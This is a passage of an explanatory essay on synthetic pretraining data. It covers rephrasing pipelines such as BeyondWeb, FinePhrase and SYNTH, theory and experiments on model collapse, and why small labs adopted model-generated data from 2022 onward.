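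The first rewrite drops most of the page but spells out a calculation that the page left to the reader, so the student model has to predict each step. The second keeps more facts and attaches each one to a question someone might ask. Neither sounds like a baker wrote it, and a student model trained only on rewrites gets little practice with the ways people write.

WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, 2024) established the method by using Mistral-7B, an open model, to rewrite pages from a large web dataset in four styles. According to Tramel, 85 billion tokens of rephrased text were as useful for training as about 300 billion tokens of web text. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC applied the method at full pretraining scale. It has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which about 1.9 trillion are synthetic, and the prompt for each page depends on the page's quality.

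A developer can also rewrite code. Tramel cites SwallowCode, a 2025 project in which models trained on rewritten code scored 17 points higher on HumanEval than models trained on code that had only been filtered.

### BeyondWeb and the search for a cause

DatologyAI's BeyondWeb rewrites well-chosen pages in many ways. It turns some into questions and answers, makes others more like teaching material, and reorganises others to pack in more information. The company trained student models of three sizes on mixtures of 60% RedPajama and 40% synthetic text and averaged their accuracy over 14 tests.

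| Synthetic part of the mixture | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RedPajama only) | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| WRAP, question-and-answer style | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Best part of Nemotron-CC's rewrites | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

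The gain over web text is about 7 points at every model size, as expected if synthetic text is better training material. If it helped only very small models, the gain should shrink as model size increases. However, the largest model tested is small by commercial standards, and RedPajama is a weak baseline.

To find out where the gain comes from, DatologyAI ran shorter experiments, training 1-billion-parameter student models on 20 billion tokens each. No single cause explained the whole gain. Raising the share of natural conversation in web text from under 4% to 50% added 0.9 points. Students trained on a mix of good pages and rewrites of them made with a standard prompt scored 49.2%, compared with 45.5% for students that read the originals twice. Applying the same prompt to poor pages gave a score of 48.6%. The full BeyondWeb method reached 50.4%.

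Variety mattered more in long runs. Models trained on only question-and-answer rewrites improved quickly and then levelled off, while BeyondWeb's lead kept growing. Tramel cites a similar result from Moonshot's Kimi K2, where ten different rewrites used once each did at least as well as one rewrite used ten times.

DatologyAI has not released the BeyondWeb data, so outside researchers cannot repeat the main result. Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face tried with two BeyondWeb prompts, one asking for a continuation of the page and one for a summary, and found that neither beat good web text. But DatologyAI had used those two prompts as simple baselines, and its full method beat both by about 4 points, so the Hugging Face test is weak evidence about BeyondWeb itself.

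### The FinePhrase experiments

The Hugging Face study, published in April 2026, is the most careful public comparison of formats. Each student model had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 21 billion tokens. In the standard setup, half of these tokens came from pages in FineWeb, a large open web dataset, that a classifier had rated as highly educational. The other half were rewrites of such pages by the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model. The researchers averaged results over 12 tests. The scores are evidently not plain percentages, since DCLM scores 9.25 on HellaSwag, where guessing would get 25%. They are useful only for comparison with each other.

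| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Highly rated FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM only | 13.77 |
| Half rewrites as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewrites as frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewrites with Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer prompt | 14.58 |
| Half rewrites as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewrites as mathematical problems | 15.31 |

Nemotron-CC's four other prompts for good pages, which mostly ask for plainer or denser prose, scored between 11.81 and 13.17, all below DCLM. So rewriting alone does not improve a page. The formats that worked reorganised the content around questions, steps or tables.

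The mathematical format raised the score on GSM8K only from 10.87 to 12.36, but raised SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, from 42.56 to 53.81. SQuAD alone accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points by which this format beat DCLM. Scores on three tests of everyday common sense fell. The student models had trained on millions of short texts, each followed by a question and an answer, which seems to have improved their reading comprehension more than their arithmetic. Whether this makes the text better training material or better practice for the tests depends on what the model is for. The gain is real for an assistant, since answering questions about a passage is a large part of its work.

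Using a generator larger than 1 billion parameters did not help. With mathematical rewrites, the score was 13.80 for the Gemma 3 generator with 270 million parameters, 15.31 for the one with 1 billion, and 14.76 for the one with 27 billion. The result held roughly for students from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. DatologyAI found that gains leveled off later, with scores rising 1.5 points between generators of 1 and 3 billion parameters and only 0.4 more at 8 billion. Its best rewrites came from the generator with the lowest test scores of the four it compared.

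The generator's model family mattered more in Hugging Face's tests. SmolLM2 averaged 16.55 over the four new formats, while the other five families scored between 14.49 and 15.54, but its output was often bad. Only 57.3% of the equations in its mathematical rewrites were correct, against 78.9% for Qwen 3, and 23% of its "problems" contained no digits. It turned a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams into a "problem" asking who he was and a "solution" summarising his career.

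Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's result to the variety of its rewrites. In samples of ten thousand rewrites, SmolLM2 had 1,897 different openings and Qwen 3 had 40. This explanation fits those two models but not the rest. Gemma 3 had 1,857 different openings and came fifth of six, while Falcon 3 had 476 and came second. The paper also suggests that SmolLM2 did well because its post-training included rewriting tasks, which seems at least as likely.

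FinePhrase, the dataset that resulted from these tests, therefore uses SmolLM2 and all four formats. Its table rewrites scored 17.18, which is 3.4 points above DCLM. Repeated runs with different random starting points varied by less than half a point, so chance does not explain the gain.

### Whether the generator adds knowledge

A sceptic could accept all these scores and still argue that the gain comes from the generators' knowledge. The generators were trained on far more text than the students, and some of that knowledge may end up in the rewrites. One of DatologyAI's experiments supports this suspicion. Llama 3.1 wrote continuations of web pages, and a student trained on 10 billion tokens of web text plus 10 billion of continuations scored 46.2%, the same as a student trained on 20 billion tokens of real text. The researchers note that the generator could have been adding information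 from its own training.

The results on generator size are evidence against the idea that rewrites help because of the generator's knowledge. If that were the reason, a model of 27 billion parameters should produce better rewrites than one of 1 billion, because it contains far more knowledge.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, used no outside teacher. They pretrained a model on a fixed collection of web documents, then searched the collection for pairs on related subjects, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They trained the model to write the second document of a pair when given the first, so everything it knew came from the same collection. Then they ran it over the whole collection and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the originals and the new documents together.

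With both 10 billion and 50 billion tokens of real text, the method beat training on the same text repeated 20 times, by 0.14 to 3.74 points depending on the test. Student models trained on 20 times as much fresh human text still did better. So some of the benefit of synthetic text doesn't require a stronger teacher model, but the gain here was only over heavy repetition, where extra passes help little.

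Synthetic text may help models most with learning facts. Tramel describes a 2025 experiment at Meta in which a model with 8 billion parameters trained on timelines, concept maps, mnemonics and other study aids made from Wikipedia. It recalled obscure facts as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The facts were already in Wikipedia, and the varied restatements helped the small model retain them.

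### SYNTH, a dataset with no web pages

Pleias took this view further than anyone since the first phi models. It released its SYNTH dataset in November 2025 and described it in full in September 2026. The dataset contains almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's volunteers have listed about 50,000 of these articles as the most important, and the rest fill gaps in law, medicine and chemistry. *It's All Training* puts the source passages at about 80 million tokens, so each source token yields roughly a thousand tokens of training text.

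The generators are two small models that Pleias first trained on examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One writes questions, and the other writes a reasoning trace and an answer, using the source passage and the most closely related passage from another part of the collection. Other pipelines make arithmetic problems, editing tasks, creative writing and questions to answer from supplied sources.

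Pleias found that a large model with rotating instructions kept asking the same few kinds of question. It therefore uses constraint sampling, which takes the choice away from the model. Before each question, a program draws a value at random on each of several scales:

- the type of question, from six kinds such as comparative, predictive or problem-solving
- the difficulty, from simple, moderate or complex
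- the person asking, who may be an expert, a professional or an informal reader
- the outcome, which is an ordinary answer 80% of the time, a negative one 10%, an absurd question 5% and an ambiguous one 5%
- the language, and in a newer part of the data the style, which is direct, indirect or oral

The first four scales allow 216 combinations, and the program draws 100 times for each passage. For a passage about tides, one draw might call for a simple comparative question from an informal reader, such as why the sea rises twice a day when there is only one Moon. Another might call for an absurd question from a professional, such as how to schedule shipping around the tides on the Moon, and the right answer would correct the premise. About 20 of the 100 questions are answered with a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without them, every question in the data would have a confident answer, and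 the student model would learn to give one even when it lacked the information.

Pleias can train models in a single stage, without post-training. All of SYNTH consists of questions, reasoning and answers, so models trained on it follow instructions as soon as pretraining ends.

The method also limits what these models know. Pleias's largest student uses about 1 billion of its parameters for each token. On 500 subjects from the source articles, 82% of its checkable claims were correct when it attempted an answer. On 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles, it declined to answer 67% of the time, and only 62% of its checkable claims were correct when it did answer. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined only 7% of the time on the new subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

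### Two verdicts on SYNTH

Pleias reports that SYNTH beats web-type data by 11 to 17 points, but Niklaus and colleagues put SYNTH last among the four synthetic datasets they compared, at 10.03, below DCLM's 13.77. The two teams set up their tests very differently.

| | Hugging Face's test | Pleias's test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of student | 1.2 billion parameters | 600 million parameters |
| Training tokens | 21 billion | about 158 billion |
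| Rival text | DCLM and other filtered web pages | English Wikipedia, or text from educational PDFs |
| Post-training | none | none for SYNTH, about 100 million tokens for the rivals |
| Form of the questions | plain text after three solved examples | chat layout, no examples, SYNTH students reason first |
| Result | SYNTH 10.03, DCLM 13.77 | multiple choice: SYNTH 42.2%, rivals 26.1% and 25.1% |

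Test format probably explains more of the difference than anything else. Models trained on SYNTH have seen questions only in a chat layout with a reasoning trace before the answer, and the Hugging Face test has neither. Pleias's test uses a format that is less familiar to the rival models. After a short course of post-training, they had to name a letter in a chat, and they scored about 25%, the chance level for four options. Pleias argues that format can't be the whole reason, since the rivals had practised it. But a score at chance can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that hasn't learned to express it. The Hugging Face style of scoring could have, but Pleias didn't report it for these models.

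The token budget seems to matter less than one might expect. Pleias's students read over seven times as many tokens with half the parameters, which should help them, but Pleias's launch post, *SYNTH* (2025), reports that a student of 321 million parameters already did better than chance on MMLU from about step 9,000, or roughly 9 billion tokens. If SYNTH works that early, 21 billion tokens should have been enough to show some effect in a test that suited it.

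The larger student may have put SYNTH at some disadvantage, because a model with twice the parameters can hold more information than 58,698 articles contain and gains more from the breadth of the web. The Hugging Face scores are consistent with this, as SYNTH came close to DCLM on school mathematics (10.05 against 10.87) but scored less than half as much on trivia. Its HellaSwag score of 4.71 is lower than that of any student trained purely on rewrites, which suggests that the SYNTH run had no web text mixed in, though the paper is unclear about this.

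Pleias also compared SYNTH with weak baselines. The model trained on Wikipedia went through the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times, long past the point where repetition helps. The model trained on PDFs read 130 billion tokens little more than once, which makes it the fairer comparison, but neither model was trained on a broad, well-filtered web dataset such as DCLM. The Pleias result is good evidence that SYNTH turns a very small model into a usable assistant quickly, but weak evidence that models learn more from SYNTH than from good web text. Testing that would require training one model on DCLM and another on SYNTH with the same number of tokens, post-training the DCLM model properly, and scoring both in both formats.

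## The view that training on model output degrades models

Most of the gains from synthetic text come from a single step, in which a student model learns from a generator trained mainly on human text. Researchers who warn of model collapse worry about the student becoming the next generator, either by a developer's design or because model-written pages fill the web where developers collect training text. They argue that each step loses a little of what people wrote and that later steps can't recover it, so the losses add up.

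### Where the losses come from

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace the losses to three kinds of error. For example, a developer might train a model, use it to generate a dataset the same size as the original, and train the next model on that dataset alone.

The main error comes from finite samples. An item with probability q will be missing from a sample of M items with probability (1 − q)^M. A phrase that appears on average once in a million words will be absent from a million-word sample 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample is unlikely to produce it.

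The second error comes from models that can't represent their data, no matter how much of it there is. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts its highest probability in the gap between them. The third comes from training, which may not find the best fit the model is capable of.

These errors can make each other worse. An overfitted model may assign probability to things that never occurred in its data. Some of them then appear in the next dataset, where nothing marks them as mistakes.

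### A bell curve copied a hundred times

To see the effect of sampling error alone, suppose adult heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100 cm².

1. Measure n = 100 people and fit a normal distribution to them, using the sample's mean and its variance (the average squared distance from that mean).
2. Draw 100 new heights from the fitted distribution and throw the old ones away.
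3. Fit a new distribution to the new heights, and repeat.

The variance shrinks because a sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average, each fit to n samples has (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the distribution they came from. After t generations, (1 − 1/n)^t of the original variance is left on average. For n = t = 100 this is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The mean drifts too. The mean of 100 draws differs from the source's mean by a random error, whose variance is the source's variance divided by n, the number of draws. Each generation starts from the previous generation's mean, so the errors accumulate. If the variance stayed the same, the expected squared error after t generations would be t × variance / n, which is 100 cm² after 100 generations, a typical error of 10 cm. Because the variance shrinks, each new error tends to be smaller, and the expected squared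 error is 63 cm², a typical error of about 8 cm.

| Generations | Average variance left | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.0 cm |
| 10 | 90% | 3.1 cm |
| 50 | 61% | 6.3 cm |
| 100 | 37% | 8.0 cm |
| 300 | 5% | 9.8 cm |

On average, the remaining variance and the squared error in the mean always add up to the original 100 cm², so as the distribution narrows, its mean tends to drift further from the true one.

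The averages understate how much variance a chain usually loses. A few chains keep a wide spread by chance and pull the average up, while a typical chain has only about 13% of its variance left after 100 generations. Computing the variance with n − 1 instead of n removes the average shrinkage, and the simple formula for the mean then holds exactly. But a typical chain still keeps only about 36% of its variance, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually goes to zero even with this correction.

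The speed of collapse depends on the size of the sample. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the spread vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are examples in each generation's sample. With a billion examples that would take about a billion generations, so sampling error alone would not soon erase anything common in a large dataset.

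A growing dataset slows the loss of variance but may not stop it. If n is the size of the dataset in each generation, the fraction of variance left is the product of the factors (1 − 1/n) over all generations. It falls to zero if the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + … grows without limit, as it does when the dataset grows by the same amount each time, from 100 to 200 to 300. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that the dataset has to grow faster than linearly to prevent this, and faster still if the fitting method is biased. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis in Munich, proves that collapse occurs in such simple settings unless the data grow fast enough or the developer keeps the old data.

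Many generators also lose variety by design, because users prefer typical, well-formed output. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, call this sampling bias. For a normal distribution, they multiply the variance by a factor λ before drawing each new sample. With λ = 0.9 and n = 100, about a third of the variance is left after ten generations. Sampling error alone would take about a hundred generations to remove as much. The loss from λ doesn't depend on n, so a larger dataset doesn't reduce it.

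### Nine generations of Wikipedia

Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had pretrained. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens that should follow each block, and fine-tuned the next model on that text. Each generated dataset was as large as the original. They ran the experiment five times and show output up to the ninth generation.

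The paper reports perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that a model predicts the next token about as well as a guess among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after it was fine-tuned on the real articles. The paper gives the later loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, although that fits poorly with the 34, or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

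The text deteriorated more obviously. One prompt was about who designed medieval English church towers. The model trained on real articles continued with a muddled passage on Revival architecture. The first generation after it wrote about St Peter's Basilica and a Pope Innocent, the fifth listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The researchers suspected that repetition alone might explain this, so they penalised the models for repeating themselves. That made performance worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original. Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, along with some that it would almost never have produced. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers included a random 10% of the real articles in each generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly.

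The experiment is less direct evidence for the sampling theory than it appears. Each model wrote its text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. The datasets therefore contained each model's most typical writing, and this bias probably caused much of the decline. Facebook researchers had already found the same problem in back-translation after a single generation.

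The set-up was also harsh in other ways. In the main version, each generated dataset replaced the real one, and nobody filtered the output. The set-up was lenient in one respect, because each generation started from the model that had scored best on real Wikipedia text, which the researchers say probably reduced the damage. They expect larger models trained from scratch to collapse too, but chose not to test this because of the energy it would use.

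### Image models trained on their own images

Alemohammad and colleagues trained a new image model from scratch in each generation and varied its training data. They measured quality as the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity as the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

| Training data for each new model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only images from earlier models | Quality, diversity or both fell over the generations |
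| The original real images plus generated ones | The same decline, but slower |
| New real images plus generated ones | Performance settled at a stable level if there were enough real images |

They tested the first of these loops with StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, and 70,000 photographs of faces. Cross-hatched marks on the faces grew stronger with each generation and were obvious by the fifth. A second kind of model, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, produced illegible digits by the tenth generation.

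Sampling bias changed how the model declined. When the researchers biased the digit model toward typical images, its digits stayed realistic, but diversity fell to zero and the model kept producing almost the same ten examples. Inspecting single images would not have revealed the problem.

Keeping the 70,000 real faces in every training set only delayed the loss of quality. Adding new real images in each generation worked better, and the models converged to a level of performance that didn't depend on how good the first one was. However, later theoretical work, reviewed in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), has found that keeping the original real data can be enough to prevent collapse in simpler models.

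In simulations with normal distributions, Alemohammad and colleagues also found that a moderate amount of synthetic data could help, because it carried information from real samples used to train earlier models. Beyond a threshold, adding more did harm. The tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data fell as the amount of real data grew. If this carries over to language models, small groups with little real data have the most to gain from synthetic data.

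An image model can also stop producing new images. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained image models on small colour pictures generated by the previous model. Starting from 32,768 real pictures, the early models produced new images, but later ones could only copy their training data. Starting from 1,024, the copying began in the first generation. Shi and colleagues think this matters more than shrinking variance, which they consider too slow to worry about in practice. The generated pictures covered about the same range as before but clumped into many tight groups, which are easier to memorise.

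### Strong model collapse

In the experiments above, models decline over successive generations, sometimes within about five. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use "collapse" for an effect that requires only one generation. They say a model has collapsed if adding more training data eventually stops improving it because a fixed share of that data is synthetic.

They prove this for regression, where the task is to predict a number y from a list x of d numbers. In the real data, y is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus random noise with variance σ². In the synthetic data, the weights are slightly different, so the labels are off in a consistent way. Let c² be the average squared difference between the two kinds of label, p the synthetic share and n the total number of examples. When n is much larger than d, the error on real data is approximately

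σ² · d/n + p² · c².

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not depend on n. With plenty of data, the best fit to the mixture is a weighted average of the two sets of weights. This average differs from the real weights by p times the difference between the two sets, and squaring that gives p²c². Collecting more of the same mixture makes the estimate of this average more precise but does not move the average closer to the real weights.

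This holds for any synthetic share above zero, but the size of the effect depends on p². The paper's abstract gives 1 example in 1,000 as an illustration, while an earlier version, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), gave 1%. The table below assumes c² equals σ², which makes the synthetic labels poor.

| Synthetic share | Error that more data can't remove | Examples per weight before that error equals the rest |
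|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | one millionth of σ² | about 1,000,000 |
| 1% | one ten-thousandth of σ² | about 10,000 |
| 10% | one hundredth of σ² | about 100 |

At a synthetic share of 0.1%, extra data stops helping only after the model has become extremely accurate. The result matters in practice at larger shares, or when the synthetic data is much worse.

The proof also assumes that the synthetic labels stay wrong by the same amount however large the dataset becomes, and that their errors are unrelated to the truth. It assumes that the inputs are the same in both kinds of data, so the generator never contributes a useful new question. The model is either linear or a simplified neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer. The theory therefore leaves out generated answers that a program has checked, for which c² could be close to zero.

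In the simplified networks, larger models generally degraded more when the synthetic data was poor, although the theory predicts that models with very many parameters relative to their data degrade less. Dohmatob and colleagues also tried a fix in which each new model relabels the synthetic examples for the next round. Error then fell at the normal rate as data grew, but stayed higher than for a model trained on the real examples alone.

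Their test on language models is weaker evidence than their mathematics. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on children's stories, had it write more stories from the same prompts, and trained new models on mixtures with synthetic shares from 0.1% to 100%. Even moderate shares slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected the plateau to follow but had not measured it. The "real" stories were also written by a model, Mixtral, so the experiment compared text from a stronger generator with text from a weaker one. At larger scale, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on synthetic data did not necessarily hurt the model.

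### What would disappear first

If collapse does occur, it should begin with whatever is rare. A simple example is a model that learns only how often each word occurs in a large corpus. Each model writes a new corpus of the same size by drawing words at those frequencies, and the next model learns from it. A standard calculation for this kind of random copying gives the chance that a word has vanished by a given generation.

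| Times the word appears in the human corpus | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

A word that appears ten times lasts about ten times as long as a word that appears once, which agrees with Suresh and colleagues' finding that survival time is roughly proportional to the original count. If the loop ran forever, only one word would remain. Shumailov and colleagues show that a word's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also finds that a simple statistical language model always collapses when it trains only on synthetic data, and that the outcome depends on the synthetic share when real data is mixed in.

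*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) tests this view on n-gram models, which predict each word by counting what followed the previous few words in a corpus. When such a model was trained repeatedly on its own output, its vocabulary shrank, and rare words and phrases disappeared first. Replacing a smaller fraction of the corpus with model output at each step slows the loss but leads to the same result.

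A rare fact is vulnerable in this way because it may appear on only a handful of pages, and the number of those pages is the relevant sample size even if the corpus has trillions of tokens. The closest evidence from pretraining is the poor trivia score of models trained on Cosmopedia, though that probably came from the choice of prompts rather than from sampling.

Dialects and minority views are a different case. A spelling that 2% of writers use appears millions of times on the web, so sampling error would take an enormous number of generations to remove it, but sampling bias could remove it in a few. Developers often set a generator's temperature, a number that controls how random its choices are, below 1, which makes probable words even more probable. At a temperature of 0.8, a spelling with a 2% share falls to about 0.8% in the first generation, 0.2% in the second and 0.05% in the third,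 if each model learns the frequencies exactly. If the generator always chose the most probable word, the spelling would disappear in the first generation.

Real language models have some protection against this loss because they use context. A model continuing a passage in Scots may well give Scots words the highest probability. Scots could still be lost from the training data, though, if few prompts led the generator to write in it.

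Shumailov and colleagues argue that fairness depends on preserving improbable events, because these often concern marginalised groups. They infer this from the theory; their experiment measured perplexity on Wikipedia and did not test dialects, minority opinions or facts about particular groups. The image experiments give more direct evidence of lost variety, but only for faces and digits.

A developer who checks only average benchmark scores would probably miss the early stage of such losses. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that performance on rare names and subjects declines early, and recommend tracking the number of distinct phrases in a model's output and the share taken by the most common ones. Ott likewise describes an early stage in which average performance looks stable while rare patterns fade.

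## Did lack of money make small labs go first?

University groups were training on model output by early 2023, and the usual explanation is that they couldn't afford anything else. This is plausible, since Alpaca's 52,000 examples cost under $500. But the hundredfold gap that Lambert reports between the price of a person's judgement and a model's applies to large companies too, so it can't by itself explain why small groups would go first. If lack of money was the reason, poor groups should have started before rich ones that had the same opportunity, and they should have cut back once they had more money.

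There are four rival explanations to lack of money. Small groups had a stronger model to copy, while the leading companies didn't. Large companies may have done the same work and published less of it. Some early projects had aims that more money wouldn't have met. And small teams had less to lose than large companies if they broke another company's terms of service.

### Who published what, and when

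These are publication dates, which can trail the work by months.

| Date | Organisation | What it did | Model that produced the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | University of Edinburgh, three researchers | Back-translation | Its own |
| 2015 | Google, large company | Hinton's original distillation | Its own |
| 2018 | Facebook, large company | Back-translation at scale | Its own |
| October 2022 | Google | Trained a model on its own answers | Its own |
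| December 2022 | Anthropic, under 100 staff | AI labels for harm in Constitutional AI | Its own |
| December 2022 | University of Washington and other institutions | Self-Instruct | OpenAI's |
| December 2022 | Tel Aviv University and Meta | Unnatural Instructions | OpenAI's |
| March 2023 | Stanford, small university team | Alpaca | OpenAI's |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, about 375 staff | Used GPT-4 to grade answers and write examples for its own post-training | Its own |
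| April 2023 | Microsoft, large company, with Peking University | Evol-Instruct | OpenAI's |
| June 2023 | Microsoft | phi-1 and Orca | OpenAI's |
| September 2023 | Google | Tested AI feedback against human feedback | Its own |

Small groups did not go first overall. Huang, Gu and colleagues published *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* in October 2022, two months before Self-Instruct came out. They gave a model of 540 billion parameters only the questions from several reasoning datasets and trained it on its own answers. Accuracy rose by 1.1% to 7.7% on six of the datasets. Hardly anyone outside the largest companies had a model that size. Universities led in the narrower practice of using a company's model to write example answers for a smaller model of their own.

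| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of money | Poor groups start first and cut back once they have money | Washington, Stanford | Google, Facebook, Microsoft |
| A stronger model to copy | Groups use someone else's model, soon after they can get access to it | Stanford, Microsoft, Tel Aviv and Meta | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Large companies published less | Their use comes to light late or only in outline | OpenAI, partly phi-1 | Google, Anthropic |
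| Aims other than saving money | Researchers name goals that a bigger budget wouldn't meet | Anthropic, phi-1 | Stanford |
| Less legal risk | Small groups use outside models that larger companies avoid | Stanford | Meta |

### What changed in late 2022

Universities were no richer in 2019 than in 2022, and human labels were expensive in both years, so a shortage of money can't explain why small labs took up synthetic data when they did. What had changed by 2022 was the models. When Honovich and colleagues trained a student model on answers written by plain GPT-3, its score collapsed, but OpenAI's instruction-following models wrote usable answers. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and that more than a million people had tried it within five days. Some of them later posted the conversations that Vicuna's developers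 used to train it. Alpaca came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and Orca, which learned from GPT-4, came out three months after GPT-4.

Self-Instruct fits the copying explanation less well. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3, a 2020 model, to generate the data and then trained the same model on it, so they were not copying a stronger model. Their $600 bill is consistent with the scarcity explanation, which may be right for this project.

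Microsoft is the best evidence that labs took up synthetic data to copy stronger models rather than because they lacked money. By January 2023 it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, which Kahn puts at 15% of Microsoft's pretax profit over the previous 12 months. It could have paid for any dataset in the table, but it relied on OpenAI for the strongest language models, and its researchers used those models to write their data.

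Gunasekar and colleagues explained their choice of training data for phi-1 mostly in terms of quality. Many of the public code samples they looked at did no meaningful computation or made no sense without other files, and they wanted text as clear and balanced as a good textbook. They did have GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 code samples to avoid "tedious human-annotation efforts". Human annotators would have cost about $67,000 at the $0.67 per label that Google researchers later estimated.

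However, a rich company can give a research team a small budget. Pretraining phi-1 took about 770 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,300 even at $3 an hour. We therefore can't infer from the company's profits whether the team could have paid people to write a billion tokens of textbooks.

AI feedback also spread slowly despite its low price. Lee and colleagues at Google estimated that it cost less than a tenth as much as human feedback, a saving that should have attracted poor groups most. Yet in Interconnects' *Beyond human data* (2023), Lambert wrote that few people had tried it since Anthropic's paper, although he considered it manageable for small teams. He blamed a confusing launch and the lack of a standard recipe. Training on model-written answers had spread faster because it resembled the fine-tuning researchers already did. Small groups did not widely use model-written preference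 data until late 2023.

The developers of Vicuna used GPT-4 to grade their finished model but not to produce training data on the scale that reinforcement learning needs. Lambert thought the main reason was the price of OpenAI's service. So lack of money can delay the use of synthetic data as well as encourage it. He also compared sellers of human data to sellers of scarce chips, because a buyer needed some standing even to begin a conversation and usually couldn't get as much as it wanted. A small group might have turned to a model for data because no vendor would deal with it, even if it had the money.

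### What large companies kept quiet

OpenAI disclosed in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model had graded answers during its own post-training and had written examples meant to reduce invented facts. OpenAI described this only briefly and withheld details of how it built its datasets. The work must have begun before the report was published, so it may well have been under way when the Self-Instruct paper appeared. Microsoft was more open about phi-1 but omitted some details of how it generated the data "for proprietary reasons".

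The publication explanation is hard to test because it predicts that labs would not disclose their work. Google and Anthropic are evidence against it, since both published early and in detail. But a company can publish some of its projects and not others, so their papers don't show that they had nothing else under way. In late 2023, Lambert could report only a rumour, in his newsletter Interconnects, that Anthropic was using much more synthetic data than it had described.

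Legal risk probably affected who used which generator. According to Lambert, open-model developers argued for months in 2023 about whether OpenAI's terms allowed them to train on its models' output, but by the end of the year the argument had stopped and nearly all of them were doing it. NVIDIA, a large company with more to lose, released a 70-billion-parameter chat model trained without OpenAI output. Microsoft was unusually safe as OpenAI's main investor. But Meta researchers worked on Unnatural Instructions, which used an OpenAI model, and Anthropic now accuses Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, of copying on a far greater scale than any university could manage. Low legal risk also doesn't explain why a group would want the data in the first place.

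### Anthropic in December 2022

People often cite Anthropic as a small laboratory that turned to AI feedback because it had to. It was indeed small. In April 2022, Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million, after $124 million the year before, and that it had around 40 staff. It had 85 at the start of 2023, when OpenAI had more than 300, according to The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Kahn cites documents in which OpenAI projected spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022, which is 59% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised since its founding. Google's search business brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of that year, an average of more than $704 million every two days.

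Anthropic's funding was also less secure than these sums suggest. Sam Bankman-Fried had led the April round, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November. But Google soon replaced him as a backer. ForkLog's *Google Invests $300m in ChatGPT Rival*, citing the Financial Times, dates Google's purchase of about 10% of the company to the end of 2022. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, reports that the two companies announced their partnership the following February.

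Anthropic could still have afforded human labels. Constitutional AI used 182,831 model-generated comparisons for harmlessness. The same number of human labels would have cost about $122,000 at $0.67 each, or $1.8 million at $10 each, the top of Lambert's usual range. The higher figure is about 0.26% of what Anthropic had raised. The company had also already collected several hundred thousand human preference labels for earlier work.

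Bai and colleagues did not list money among their reasons for the method. One reason they did list was that it let them change the training goal without a new round of labelling. Each round takes staff time to write instructions for labellers and check their work, and a company of 85 people has little time to spare.

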